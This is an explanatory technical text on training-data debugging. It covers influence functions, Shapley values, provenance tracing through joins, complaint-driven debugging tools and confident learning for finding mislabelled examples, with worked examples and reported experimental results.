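The total loss in least squares and logistic regression normally has a single minimum, so retraining after a small change to the data gives parameters close to the original ones. A neural network's loss has many minima, and retraining may lead to a different one. The loss can also curve downward in some directions at the end of training, and then the inverse Hessian no longer gives the move to a new minimum. Koh and Liang dealt with this by adding a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal, a technique called damping.

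Random seeds, which determine the starting parameters and data order, are another difficulty. The high scores for exact unrolling come from retraining with the same seed, so they measure how well it predicts what one particular model would have done. Lee and colleagues compared rankings of the same text blocks between runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into parameter updates) and found rank correlations of at most 0.09. A developer who deletes the most harmful blocks and retrains with a new seed may therefore see no benefit.

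Results for whole kinds of data were more stable. In every run, worked arithmetic examples were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, by a factor of more than two in the larger model. As a group, though, the worked examples were helpful. When Lee and colleagues deleted all of them and continued training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they deleted the same number of random blocks.

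One remedy is to average estimates over several training runs. Vary and colleagues did this for EK-FAC, TracIn and SOURCE, using up to 30 runs for SOURCE. Averaging is suited to estimating what the data tends to cause, but it cannot explain a failure that occurs with only one seed.

Many methods also assume plain gradient descent, although developers train most large models with the AdamW optimizer. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares, and uses them to set a separate step size for each parameter. An example therefore affects later steps through these averages as well as the parameters.

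Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, divided the errors of unrolling methods into three kinds: mismatches between the formula and the actual training procedure, approximations in the formula, and computer effects such as rounding. They found that the most important mismatch was in the optimizer and that computer effects were small.

To obtain the true effect of an example, they left it out of one training step and repeated the rest of the run unchanged. They then compared the usual formula with a version they derived for AdamW. The table gives rank correlations with the true effects:

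| Model | Step size | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

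The correct formula raised the correlation in every case, but the relative improvements can be misleading. The largest was a sixfold increase in the first row, and it only brought the correlation to 0.09, which is still nearly useless.

Most of the remaining error came from assuming that each change has a linear effect. This error grew with the step size and with the number of training steps after the example was used. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that predicts the size of the error for each example without retraining. Its predictions had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors in tests on small networks, so a developer could use it to decide which scores to distrust.

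Errors over many steps also explain the poor result for full training in *MathaMAGICal*. The derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% growth multiplies a number by about 10^53, which is too large for the usual 32-bit format, and 45% of the scores overflowed. Capping the derivative kept the scores finite, but they were still inaccurate. Exact unrolling therefore currently works over a stretch of about a hundred steps when a language model is trained from scratch, but not over a whole run.

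### Computing time

Exact unrolling takes about three to five times as long as training the model, and it has to be run again for each test example. In *MAGIC*, unrolling for one test image took 15 minutes on one GPU. EK-FAC and TRAK, a method that compares compressed gradients from several models, were 20 to 100 times slower for a single image, but their running time hardly increases with more test images.

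Because derivatives add, one backward pass can also cover the combined loss on several test examples. A developer who treats twenty misclassified cars as one problem needs one pass instead of twenty. Chen and colleagues tried to recover separate influence scores for 500 test examples from a small number of combined passes. With 100 passes, their best method scored 0.45 for the image classifier and 0.55 for the language model, about half of what 500 exact passes scored.

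Methods that only need gradients can collect them while the model trains, as Nautiyal's Traceprop does. It also stores the tables for K-FAC, so that developers can later investigate any prediction without going through the training data again. The table compares its effect on training time with that of LogIX, an existing tool:

| Model size | Traceprop | LogIX, fastest setting | LogIX, default setting |
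|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 2.6% | 10.7% | 147.9% |
| 6.9 billion parameters | 11.3% | 27.0% | not measured |

Traceprop was about as accurate as LogIX, scoring 0.641 to LogIX's 0.639 on a small language model trained from scratch. Part of that accuracy came from the K-FAC tables, since the same stored gradients scored 0.586 without them. Nautiyal didn't measure accuracy for the two large models, because that would have required retraining them hundreds of times.

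No method scored above 0.07 in a test on a pretrained model with 160 million parameters, adapted to judge whether film reviews are positive. Nautiyal's explanation is that such a model relies mostly on what it learned in pretraining and hardly depends on any single new example, so there is little influence to detect.

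## Shapley values, and tracing blame through joins to source records

Influence functions estimate a training example's leave-one-out score, which is the model's performance on test data with the example minus its performance without it. A negative score means the model does better without the example. But if a bad record has an exact copy in the data, both records can score near zero.

A one-nearest-neighbour model, which copies the label of the most similar training example, shows this. Suppose it has three training examples, and the one nearest to a test example has the wrong label while the other two have the right one. The model gets the test example wrong and scores 0. Without the nearest example it would score 1, so that example has a leave-one-out score of −1, and the others have 0. If someone then imports the bad record a second time, removing either copy changes nothing. All four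 examples now have a leave-one-out score of 0, so the scores can't be used to find the wrong labels.

### Averaging over every order

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the earnings of a group among its members. Applying the rule to training data means starting with no examples, adding them one at a time in some order, and recording how much the model's score changes with each addition. An example's Shapley value is the average change in score from adding it, taken over all possible orders.

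In the table, A is the nearest example and has the wrong label. B and C are the two examples with the right label. A model without training data scores 0.

| Order of arrival | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, C, A | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| C, A, B | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| C, B, A | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | −2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

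If the data contains A twice, each copy has a Shapley value of −1/4, and B and C have 1/4 each. The copies no longer hide each other's effect, because each arrives before the other in half of the orders. But they share the blame, so with five copies each has a value of only −0.06. Each error in a large group of identical errors can therefore still have a value close to zero.

The same average can be written as a sum over subsets of the training data:

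φ(i) = (1/N) × sum over all subsets S without example i of [v(S and i) − v(S)] / C(N − 1, |S|)

Here N is the number of training examples, v(S) is the score of a model trained on S, and C(N − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of the same size as S. Dividing by it gives every subset size the same total weight.

Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, list four properties that only this formula has in combination. The values of all examples add up to the score of the full dataset. Examples that always contribute the same amount get the same value. An example that never changes the score gets zero. Values for different test examples can be added together.

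Jia and colleagues wanted a fair way to pay people whose data is used to train models, such as clinical trial patients who upload their medical records. Debugging has a different goal. Splitting a payment among five identical records is reasonable, but a developer looking for errors would want five identical errors to stand out more than a single error.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation. An exact calculation requires training a model on every subset of the examples, which means 32,768 models for fifteen examples. For 1,000 examples, the number of models has 302 digits.

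Researchers therefore usually sample random orders (Monte Carlo sampling). By a standard bound that Jia and colleagues quote, estimating the values of 1,000 examples to within 0.1, with 95% probability, requires about 2,100 orders, which means training over two million models. An error of 0.1 is still too large for the estimates to be useful, because if the score is accuracy, the values add up to at most 1 and average at most 0.001. The bound covers the worst case, and in practice researchers sample far fewer orders and accept noisy values.

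### Exact values for nearest-neighbour models

For nearest-neighbour models, Jia and colleagues found a way to compute exact Shapley values without training on any subsets. The score is the number of correct labels among the K nearest examples, divided by K. Let c(i) be 1 if training example i has the same label as the test example, and 0 otherwise. After sorting the examples from nearest to farthest, the method starts with the farthest and works inward:

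φ(N) = c(N) / max(K, N)

φ(i) = φ(i + 1) + [c(i) − c(i + 1)] / K × min(K, i) / i

The second line compares each example with the next farthest one. If both have the right label, or both have a wrong one, swapping them never changes the score, so they have the same value. Otherwise, the swap matters only in subsets where either one would be among the K nearest. With K = 1, this happens only when none of the i − 1 nearer examples is present. If every subset size is equally likely, the chance of that is 1/i, the last factor in the formula.

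For the three examples above, with K = 1:

1. The farthest example has the right label, so its value is 1/3.
2. The middle example also has the right label, so its value is 1/3 + 0 = 1/3.
3. The nearest example has the wrong label, so its value is 1/3 + (0 − 1) × 1 = −2/3.

These are the same averages as in the table, computed without going through the six orders. Most of the work is sorting, so the running time grows only slightly faster than the number of examples. Jia and colleagues ran their methods on up to ten million examples, and the exact method was up to a thousand times faster than Monte Carlo sampling. If there are several test examples, the program repeats the calculation for each one and adds the results.

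A negative value for a single test example doesn't show that a training label is wrong, because c(i) only records whether that label matches the test example's. In the fifteen-row example with K = 5, the trucks and cats are equally far from the new car, so the values depend on how the program breaks the tie. If it ranks the trucks first, each mislabelled car gets −0.1, each truck 0.1 and each cat 0. If it ranks the cats first, the cars and cats all get −0.03, although the cats' labels are correct. Adding values over many test examples, including some cats, would help to separate the mislabelled cars from the correctly labelled cats.

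The values also depend on how the score is defined. With K = 5 and only two examples in a subset, both correct, the original score is 2/5, even though the model would be certain of the right answer. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, divide by the number of neighbours actually present and give a model without data the score of a random guess. With two classes, this changes the values in the three-example case to −5/6, 1/6 and 1/6. When K = 1, a mislabelled example that is farther away than all the others gets a slightly negative value instead of the zero it gets under the original formula. The revised method found mislabelled examples better on most of the datasets they tried, and was just as fast.

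Another variation gives closer neighbours more weight. Jia and colleagues' exact method for this case takes time proportional to N^K, which is impractical unless K is very small. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) looks for a faster one. It also reports that the unweighted method quickly became popular because it is efficient and works well.

Developers can use these values to approximate those of another model, but Karlaš and colleagues warn in their tutorial that the approximation is biased for large, complex models. They describe a more recent alternative, *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2025), which computes Shapley values within each small training step and adds them up over the run. It approximates the change in validation loss at each step with a Taylor expansion. With only the first term, an example's contribution doesn't depend on the other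 examples in the batch, so averaging over subsets doesn't change it. For plain gradient descent, the result is the same sum of gradient products that TracIn uses. Any difference between the two methods must come from the later terms, which include interactions between examples.

### One wrong supplier row, three wrong training rows

All these methods assign values to the joined and encoded rows that a model trains on. A developer can't do much with an encoded row, because the error is usually in a source table, and one source row can feed many training rows.

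Suppose a company trains a model to predict from a part's size and weight whether it needs a safety inspection. A table of deliveries has five rows, d1 to d5, one for each part. A table of suppliers has two rows, s1 and s2, which record whether each supplier's parts need inspection. The pipeline joins the tables by supplier to give each part a label. Someone entered "no" instead of "yes" for supplier s1, which delivered the first three parts, so the join copies this error into three training rows.

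A provenance polynomial records which source rows a training row came from. Each source row has a variable that is 1 if the row is present and 0 if it isn't. A join needs a row from each table, so it multiplies their variables. A union needs a row from only one of its inputs, so it adds the variables.

| Training row | Provenance polynomial | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d1 · s1 | wrong |
| 2 | d2 · s1 | wrong |
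| 3 | d3 · s1 | wrong |
| 4 | d4 · s2 | right |
| 5 | d5 · s2 | right |

Setting s1 to 0 makes the first three polynomials zero, so deleting that supplier row would remove three training rows. Setting d1 to 0 removes only the first training row. If a second file also contained the first delivery, as e1, and the pipeline merged the duplicates, the first polynomial would be (d1 + e1) · s1. Deleting d1 alone would then remove no training rows.

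Suppose a new part that needs inspection is most similar to the first delivery, then to the second, and so on. A one-nearest-neighbour model misclassifies it. The table compares Shapley values for the training rows with those for the source rows. Removing a source row also removes every training row that depends on it.

| What receives the value | Record | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Training rows | Each of rows 1 to 3 | −0.13 |
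| | Each of rows 4 and 5 | 0.20 |
| Source rows | Supplier s1 | −0.39 |
| | Each of deliveries d1 to d3 | −0.02 |
| | Supplier s2 | 0.28 |
| | Each of deliveries d4 and d5 | 0.09 |

The values for training rows identify three suspicious rows but not what they have in common. Among the source rows, the supplier with the wrong entry gets about sixteen times the blame of any delivery. The deliveries still get a little blame, although their own data is correct, because the wrong label can't reach the model without them.

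Leave-one-out scores would also find the supplier here, since deleting s1 removes all three bad rows and corrects the prediction. Deleting only one of the three training rows would not change the prediction. When a join has copied an error, tracing it back to the source tables can therefore matter more than using Shapley values instead of leave-one-out scores.

### DataScope

Karlaš, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines*, built DataScope to compute Shapley values for source rows. It first replaces the real pipeline with a simpler one, using two approximations:

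- It replaces the model with a nearest-neighbour classifier.
- It computes summary statistics, such as the mean used to rescale a column, once from the full data and reuses them for every subset. Otherwise each deleted row would change the mean, and with it every encoded row.

Karlaš, Dao and colleagues expect the second approximation to fail rarely with large training sets, where one row hardly changes a mean. It is riskier for statistics computed from small groups. In the patient pipeline, a clerk's typing error raised an age group's average and changed another patient's label. A tool that kept that average fixed would miss this damage, because the label would stay wrong even after the tool deleted the faulty row.

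After these approximations, DataScope can handle three kinds of pipeline. In a map pipeline, each source row becomes one training row. In a fork pipeline, a source row can become several, for example when a developer adds rotated copies of each photograph. In a one-to-many join pipeline, each training row combines a row from a main table with a row from a side table, as in the supplier example. The vast majority of 500,000 pipelines from Microsoft were map or fork pipelines, either as written or after approximation.

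To compute a source row's value, DataScope counts, for each subset size, the subsets of source rows where adding that row changes the labels of the nearest neighbours. It does this with a decision diagram, a graph that goes through the source rows one by one. At each row, the path splits into one branch where the row is present and one where it is absent, and each branch adds to a running total. Paths that have the same effect from some point on share the rest of the graph, so DataScope can count subsets without listing them. For example, if three source rows each produce five training rows, three subsets produce exactly ten training rows, because there are three ways to choose two of the source rows.

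Counting this way avoids exponential running time, but it can still be slow. For N source rows, the time grows with N² for map pipelines and with N⁴ for joins, which is a trillion for 1,000 rows. If K = 1, map and fork pipelines take only about as long as sorting. The main experiments used map and fork pipelines, so they don't show how well DataScope handles joins in practice.

### Repairing labels for accuracy and for fairness

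In the first set of experiments, Karlaš, Dao and colleagues took samples of 1,000 training examples from census, image and text datasets and flipped each label with a probability of 50%. They went through the examples starting with the lowest Shapley value, corrected any wrong labels, and measured the retrained model's accuracy on separate test data. For comparison, they also repaired examples in random order and in the order given by Monte Carlo sampling with 10 or 100 rounds.

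DataScope's order was about as good as the Monte Carlo order or better, and both beat random order. DataScope did clearly better in some cases where the pipeline produced many features, as with text and images. It was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Monte Carlo sampling for logistic regression, and up to 10,000 times faster for boosted trees, which take longer to train. Monte Carlo sampling could take an hour for 1,000 examples, but DataScope took minutes for much larger datasets, in tests with up to a million examples.

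The corruption was unusual because all the tasks had two classes, so flipping half of the labels at random left them with no information about the right answers. A method that looks for labels that disagree with the rest of the data could not find the errors. DataScope still could because it had a validation set with correct labels, which developers may not have.

The fork experiments were closer to a common practical problem. Karlaš, Dao and colleagues divided the data among 100 imaginary providers, whose error rates ranged from 0% to 100%. DataScope computed a value for each provider, and each repair corrected all of one provider's labels at once.

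A second set of experiments used two census datasets and measured fairness with the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of the gaps between men and women in true positive rate and false positive rate. Even with all labels correct, the model was unfair by this measure, and repairing labels in the best order for accuracy could make it less fair.

Using fairness instead of accuracy as the score gave better results, but only if DataScope recalculated the values after each repair. Accuracy then rose while unfairness stayed low until almost all the labels had been repaired. Without recalculation, the repair order sometimes became misleading partway through, probably because DataScope chooses the groups and error rate to compare at the start, and repairs can change which gap is largest. Recalculating after each repair would be far too slow with Monte Carlo sampling, but the faster method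 makes it practical.

### Starting from a wrong query result

People often notice a failure in a summary of many predictions rather than in a single one. *Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0* (Wu, Flokas and colleagues, 2020) describes a marketing company that uses a model to predict which shoppers will stop buying from a client's website. The client sees only a chart of the predicted number each month. If the website adds a new check-out step, the company's automatically collected training data can become wrong, and the number drops. The client can tell the number is too low, but not which predictions are wrong.

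Wu and colleagues built a system called Rain for such cases. The user enters a complaint, such as "this count should be 2", and Rain looks for training examples whose removal would make it true. They tried two methods. The first, TwoStep, finds the smallest set of predictions that would have to change, then uses influence functions to find the training examples behind those predictions. But many sets may fit equally well. If the model gives three shoppers probabilities of 0.4, 0.45 and 0.1 of leaving, it predicts that none will leave, so the count is 0. Changing any two predictions would bring the count to 2, and TwoStep has no good way to choose which two.

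The second method, Holistic, avoids this choice by adding the probabilities instead of counting predictions. The expected count is 0.95, and the squared gap to the user's number is (0.95 − 2)², or about 1.1. This gap changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so influence functions can estimate how removing each training example would affect it. For more complicated queries, Holistic replaces "x and y" with the product of their probabilities and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas are exact only if x and y are independent. Rain removes the ten examples with the highest scores, retrains the model, and repeats.

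Wu and colleagues tested both methods on systematic errors. In one dataset, they relabelled half of the matching pairs of publication records as non-matching. In a spam filter's training data, they labelled every email containing a certain word as spam. A score of 1 in the table means the method returned all the mislabelled examples before any correct ones.

| Mislabelled examples | Highest loss | Self-influence | TwoStep | Holistic |
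|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the matching publications | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Emails containing "deal" | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Emails containing "http" | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Holistic was the best method in every row, but its results on emails were poor. Most emails with "http" were spam already, so the rule changed only about 3% of the labels, which is probably why the complaint was little help in finding them. Loss and self-influence did badly throughout, as self-influence did for Alice's five cars.

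A single complaint about a total could replace a lot of manual checking. When Wu and colleagues labelled 10% of the handwritten 1s in a training set as 7s, one complaint about the number of 1s gave a score of almost 1. Someone marking individual wrong predictions had to mark more than 200 to reach 0.87. An error in the number given in the complaint did little harm, but Holistic did badly if the user asked for a lower count when the true count was higher.

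Duplicates also caused trouble in a census dataset with three attributes, where only 118 of 6,512 training rows were distinct. TwoStep and the loss ranking found none of the errors, partly because they used many rounds to remove copies of the same rows. Holistic did better, especially when it combined a complaint about the average for men with one about the average for people in their forties. The corrupted records belonged to men in their forties, so the two complaints together narrowed the search.

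### Describing the responsible rows

A list of several hundred influential examples is hard to interpret. Gopher, the system in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (2021), instead returns short descriptions of the training examples behind an unfair result, such as "women over 60 in rural counties".

Gopher uses influence functions to estimate how much each training example contributes to a measure of unfairness. It then combines conditions on the attributes to find subsets that are small but have a large effect, though each must contain a minimum share of the data. Gopher goes through these subsets from the highest score down and skips any that overlap too much with one it has already chosen, so that the final list doesn't repeat nearly the same group.

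If we replace the fairness measure with the new car's score in the fifteen-row example, "has wheels and is small" would describe exactly the five mislabelled cars. That description is probably more useful to Alice than five row numbers, because it gives her a reason to look for a script that handles cars. But a description can only use attributes that are in the data. If the faulty labels all came from one annotator and the table has no annotator column, no combination of conditions would single them out.

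Gopher also relies on influence estimates for whole groups, which can be far off, but retraining without the few subsets on the final list would be a practical check. The paper notes that a subset may contain errors, reflect historical bias, or reflect how the data was collected, and suggests consulting provenance records to find out which.

### Changing the pipeline's settings

The fault may lie in a whole dataset or a pipeline setting rather than in individual records. Lourenço, Freire and Shasha (2020), in *BugDoc*, give the example of a sales forecast that suddenly dropped because an outside data supplier had switched from monthly to weekly figures. Their tool treats the pipeline as a black box with settings, such as the input dataset, the type of model and the library version, and reruns it with different combinations to find which ones cause the failure.

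The simplest of its algorithms, Shortcut, starts with a failing run and a successful run that differ in every setting. It copies one setting at a time from the successful run into the failing one and keeps each change as long as the pipeline still fails. In their example, a run fails if it scores below 0.6:

| Run | Dataset | Model | Library version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful run | Digits | Decision tree | 1.0 | 0.8 |
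| Failing run | Iris | Gradient boosting | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Change the dataset | Digits | Gradient boosting | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Change the model too | Digits | Decision tree | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Change the version too | Digits | Decision tree | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The pipeline recovers only when the library version changes, so version 2.0 is the suspected cause. The earlier runs alone would have been misleading, because every failing run had used gradient boosting.

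Shortcut needs only one run per setting, but it can give a wrong answer if there are several causes. A setting copied from the successful run may combine with the remaining ones to cause a different failure. The pipeline then still fails, so the algorithm discards a setting that mattered. Repeating the search with several successful runs makes this less likely. For causes that involve ranges, such as a learning rate above some value, BugDoc has a slower algorithm based on decision trees.

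On artificial pipelines with known faults, BugDoc had a better balance of precision and recall than two existing tools given the same number of runs. It also found all the causes of failure in three real applications. One of these trained an image generator with six settings of up to five values each, and a single run took about ten hours. Trying all 15,625 combinations one after another would have taken almost 18 years.

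In BugDoc, a root cause is a combination of settings with which the pipeline always fails. Changing those settings may not fix the pipeline, because it can have another root cause. BugDoc can identify a bad dataset but not the bad records in it. Lourenço and colleagues suggest testing groups of records as future work, but this would again require retraining a model for each group.

### Why a record's origin doesn't show its effect

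*In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (Belhajjame, Mezrioui and Zhao, 2025) describes a way to record in memory where training rows come from, so that developers can trace them while still writing the pipeline. For a join, the record is in principle a three-dimensional table with a 1 wherever an output row came from a particular pair of input rows. If joining a table of four people with a table of two names produces two output rows, only 2 of the 16 cells contain a 1. Storing only those cells saves memory. Recording which columns each step changed also lets developers trace single values.

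Such a record shows which source rows could have affected a training row, much as a program slice does for code, but not how much they affected the model. In the supplier example, the delivery and the supplier have the same role in the polynomial d1 · s1, although their Shapley values are −0.02 and −0.39. The polynomials for the correct supplier's rows also have the same form as those for the wrong supplier's. If the new part had been most similar to the fourth delivery, the wrong supplier row would have fed the same three training rows without causing an error. ProvQML's much fuller record of training had the same limitation.

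An experiment with generated text weakly supports the same conclusion. Training a language model repeatedly on its own output tends to make it worse, and knowing where each text came from might help limit the damage. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) trained a classifier that identified, with 98.7% accuracy, which of seven models had written a text. He then had another model write 160 texts, kept half, retrained the model on those, and repeated this for three rounds. One rule for choosing which texts to keep selected those that were hardest for the classifier to assign to a single source, and another selected those that were most predictable to a separate language model.

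The two rules had fewer than half of their chosen texts in common. Yet the model's error on human-written text, measured as perplexity, rose by similar amounts: 7.37 points per round with the first rule, 7.54 with the second, and 7.39 when texts were chosen at random. With five runs for each of the two rules, the experiment could not rule out a difference between them of about one point per round in either direction. It was also a narrow test of provenance, because all the candidate texts came from the same model. The rule could only use how typical a text looked of a known source, whereas a pipeline's records show where each row came from.

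## Finding wrong labels without starting from a failure

A method that starts from a failure can only find wrong labels that contributed to a failure someone noticed. Developers can also search a dataset directly for labels that don't fit the rest of the data, as they do when they rank examples by self-influence. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) proposes a way to do this that needs only the recorded labels and a model's predicted probabilities.

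### Confident learning on six images

Suppose a dataset contains six images, each labelled "dog" or "fox". Two of the labels are wrong: image 3 shows a fox but is labelled "dog", and image 6 shows a dog but is labelled "fox".

| Image | Recorded label | Probability of dog | Probability of fox | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | 0.98 | 0.02 | dog |
| 2 | dog | 0.92 | 0.08 | dog |
| 3 | dog | 0.56 | 0.44 | fox |
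| 4 | fox | 0.38 | 0.62 | fox |
| 5 | fox | 0.55 | 0.45 | fox |
| 6 | fox | 0.93 | 0.07 | dog |

Confident learning has four steps:

1. Get the probabilities for each image from a model that never saw its label, because a model can memorise wrong labels. The usual way is to split the data into four or five parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others.
2. Compute a threshold for each class, which is the average probability of that class among the images labelled with it. For dogs this is (0.98 + 0.92 + 0.56)/3 = 0.82, and for foxes (0.62 + 0.45 + 0.07)/3 = 0.38.
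3. Count each image towards the class whose threshold it reaches. If it reaches several, the most probable of them wins, and if it reaches none, the method skips the image. An image that counts towards a class other than its recorded one is a suspect.
4. Rank the suspects by margin, the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other class.

The suspect labels are on image 6, with a margin of −0.86, and image 3, with a margin of 0.12. Flagging every label that differs from the model's most probable class would have given images 5 and 6 instead. The model rarely gives foxes a high score, so 0.45 is fairly high for a fox, and the separate thresholds account for that.

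The counts also show which classes people confuse. In the training data of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the largest count was 645 images labelled "projectile" that looked like missiles. Another large count was between two classes both called "maillot", a kind of swimsuit. Here the fault is in the list of classes, so correcting individual labels would not fix it.

To measure accuracy, Northcutt and colleagues changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10. Depending on how they distributed the errors, the default version found 86% to 88% of all the wrong labels, and 67% to 70% of the labels it flagged were wrong. These planted errors depended only on an image's true class, as the method assumes. In a sample of 500 flagged images from ImageNet's real training data, 58% had some problem, but this includes images that show several objects or belong to overlapping classes.

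### Retraining without the flagged labels

In one experiment, removing suspect labels clearly improved a model that predicted from the text of an Amazon review whether the customer had given one, three or five stars. Probably fewer than 4% of the original labels were wrong, too few for a clear test. Northcutt and colleagues therefore combined the reviews that confident learning had flagged with a random sample of the others to get a million training reviews, with an estimated 24% mislabeled.

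They then removed about 250,000 flagged reviews and retrained the model. After 50 passes through the data, its accuracy on held-out reviews was 90.2%, compared with 84.4% for a model trained on all the reviews, which had started to fit the wrong labels by then. That model's best accuracy was 86.3%, after 20 passes, so a fairer estimate of the improvement is about four percentage points. The improvement would probably be much smaller with the original share of errors.

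The comparison lacks a control that removes the same number of reviews at random. A similar experiment on ImageNet included one, and removing flagged images gave better accuracy than removing random images in nearly all cases, although the gains were moderate.

### Where disagreement misleads

Correct labels can look wrong if the example is unusual. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag labels in ten widely used test sets. They then asked five crowd workers about each flagged example, or about each of a sample for the two largest sets. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the suspected errors. The false alarms included an aeroplane photographed from inside its cockpit and a close-up of part of an old sewing machine. Deleting such examples without looking at them would remove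 the rare cases that are most useful for training a model.

Systematic errors cause the opposite problem, because a model that has learned them agrees with the wrong labels. The fifteen-row example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose Alice leaves out one car at a time, fits the least-squares model to the other fourteen rows, and flags the car if its predicted class differs from its label:

| Cars mislabelled as animals | Score of a mislabelled car | Score of a correctly labelled car | Cars flagged |
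|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | −0.62 | −0.31 | the mislabelled one |
| 2 of 5 | −0.31 | 0.00 | both mislabelled ones |
| 3 of 5 | 0.00 | 0.31 | both correct ones |
| 4 of 5 | 0.31 | 0.62 | the correct one |
| 5 of 5 | 0.62 | no such car | none |

Confident learning assumes that every vehicle is equally likely to have a wrong label, but Alice's script mislabelled every car and no trucks. Once most of the cars have the wrong label, the method flags the correctly labelled ones. If Alice changed the labels it flagged, she would mislabel those cars too.

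Starting from the failure avoids this problem, because the misclassified car comes with a correct label that the training data doesn't contain. Psi's results suggest that this approach generally works better for systematic errors than for random ones. Random errors that cause no visible failure are easier to find by searching the dataset directly.

A stronger model may even be worse at exposing systematic errors. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 classifiers on 1,428 ImageNet images whose labels crowd workers had corrected. NASNet-Large repeated the original wrong label for 19.6% of these images, compared with 6.5% for the much smaller ResNet-18. NASNet-Large ranked first and ResNet-18 last on the original labels, but ResNet-18 ranked first and NASNet-Large 29th on the corrected ones. Part of this reversal may be a selection effect, because the suspicious images and their proposed new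 labels came from a ResNet-50, which favours similar networks.

### Adding a few verified labels

A small set of trusted items, meaning examples whose labels an expert has verified, can supply the information that the training data lacks. The method that Zhang and colleagues developed, called DUTI, looks for new training labels that meet three requirements:

- A model trained on the new labels classifies the trusted items correctly.
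- The same model also agrees with the new training labels.
- As few labels as possible have changed.

Alice would need only one verified car to find all five wrong labels. Correcting three of her training cars would fix the prediction for the verified car, but the model's predictions would then conflict with the labels of the two cars still marked as animals. All the cars have the same features, so the smallest change that meets the first two requirements is to correct exactly the five wrong labels.

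Searching all possible labellings would take too long, so DUTI lets labels change partially and balances the three requirements. It starts with a high penalty for changes and halves it each round. DUTI treats the labels that change first as the most likely to be wrong, and the expert stops when the list is as long as they are willing to check.

The second requirement also helped in an experiment with 100 points on a wave-shaped curve. Zhang and colleagues turned one peak upside down, which made 24 labels wrong, and supplied three trusted points near one side of the peak. DUTI flagged points across the whole peak, while influence functions flagged only points near the trusted ones and missed half the errors.

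In a test on handwritten digits, a network labelled 400 training images from blurred copies and got 133 wrong. With 160 trusted images, DUTI suggested the right correction for more than half of the 133 within its first 200 suggestions. But few developers will be able to verify 160 labels for every 400 training images. Two other tests, on loan and income data, used trusted labels for only 40 people each, and DUTI again did better than influence functions. In those tests, a label counted as wrong if it disagreed with a classifier trained on older loan applicants or on men, so the results measure agreement with that classifier rather than with verified facts.

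Trusted items help only if they reveal the error. A verified truck or cat would not help Alice, because her model already classifies both correctly. A model can also get a trusted item wrong because it is too simple, it has overfitted, or the training data contains nothing similar. In those cases, DUTI suggests changing correct labels. It also has to retrain the model at every step of the search, which limited it to a few thousand training examples.

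### When the test label is wrong

The 2021 audit by Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels in the ten test sets were wrong on average. The table shows six of the sets:

| Test set | Flagged labels checked | Confirmed as wrong | Estimated share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
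| 20 Newsgroups (online posts) | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |

The figures are lower bounds because the crowd workers saw only flagged examples. The researchers and an experienced labeller also reviewed about a thousand flagged and a thousand unflagged ImageNet images, and found faulty labels in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since only 11% of all images were flagged, close to 20% of all labels would be faulty, and confident learning had found only about a quarter of them. In more than half of the faulty unflagged images, the recorded label was right but another class was also visible.

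*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes a new annotation of the same 50,000 validation images from scratch. Guo (2026) used it in *Hard or Mislabeled?* to work out how often an apparent failure is really a wrong test label. Of the original labels, 11.1% were wrong, not counting images that merely show additional objects. Among the images that one ResNet-50 misclassified, 28% had a wrong label. The study measured its main trend with 66 of its 103 classifiers, all 66 trained on ImageNet's labels. Among the images that all 66 misclassified, 61% had a wrong label.

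When the predictions of 66 models all differ from an image's label, the most likely explanation is that the models are right. Only 11% of these images had a correct label and a single object that no model recognised. Looking at an image takes seconds, so it makes sense to do this before computing any influence scores.

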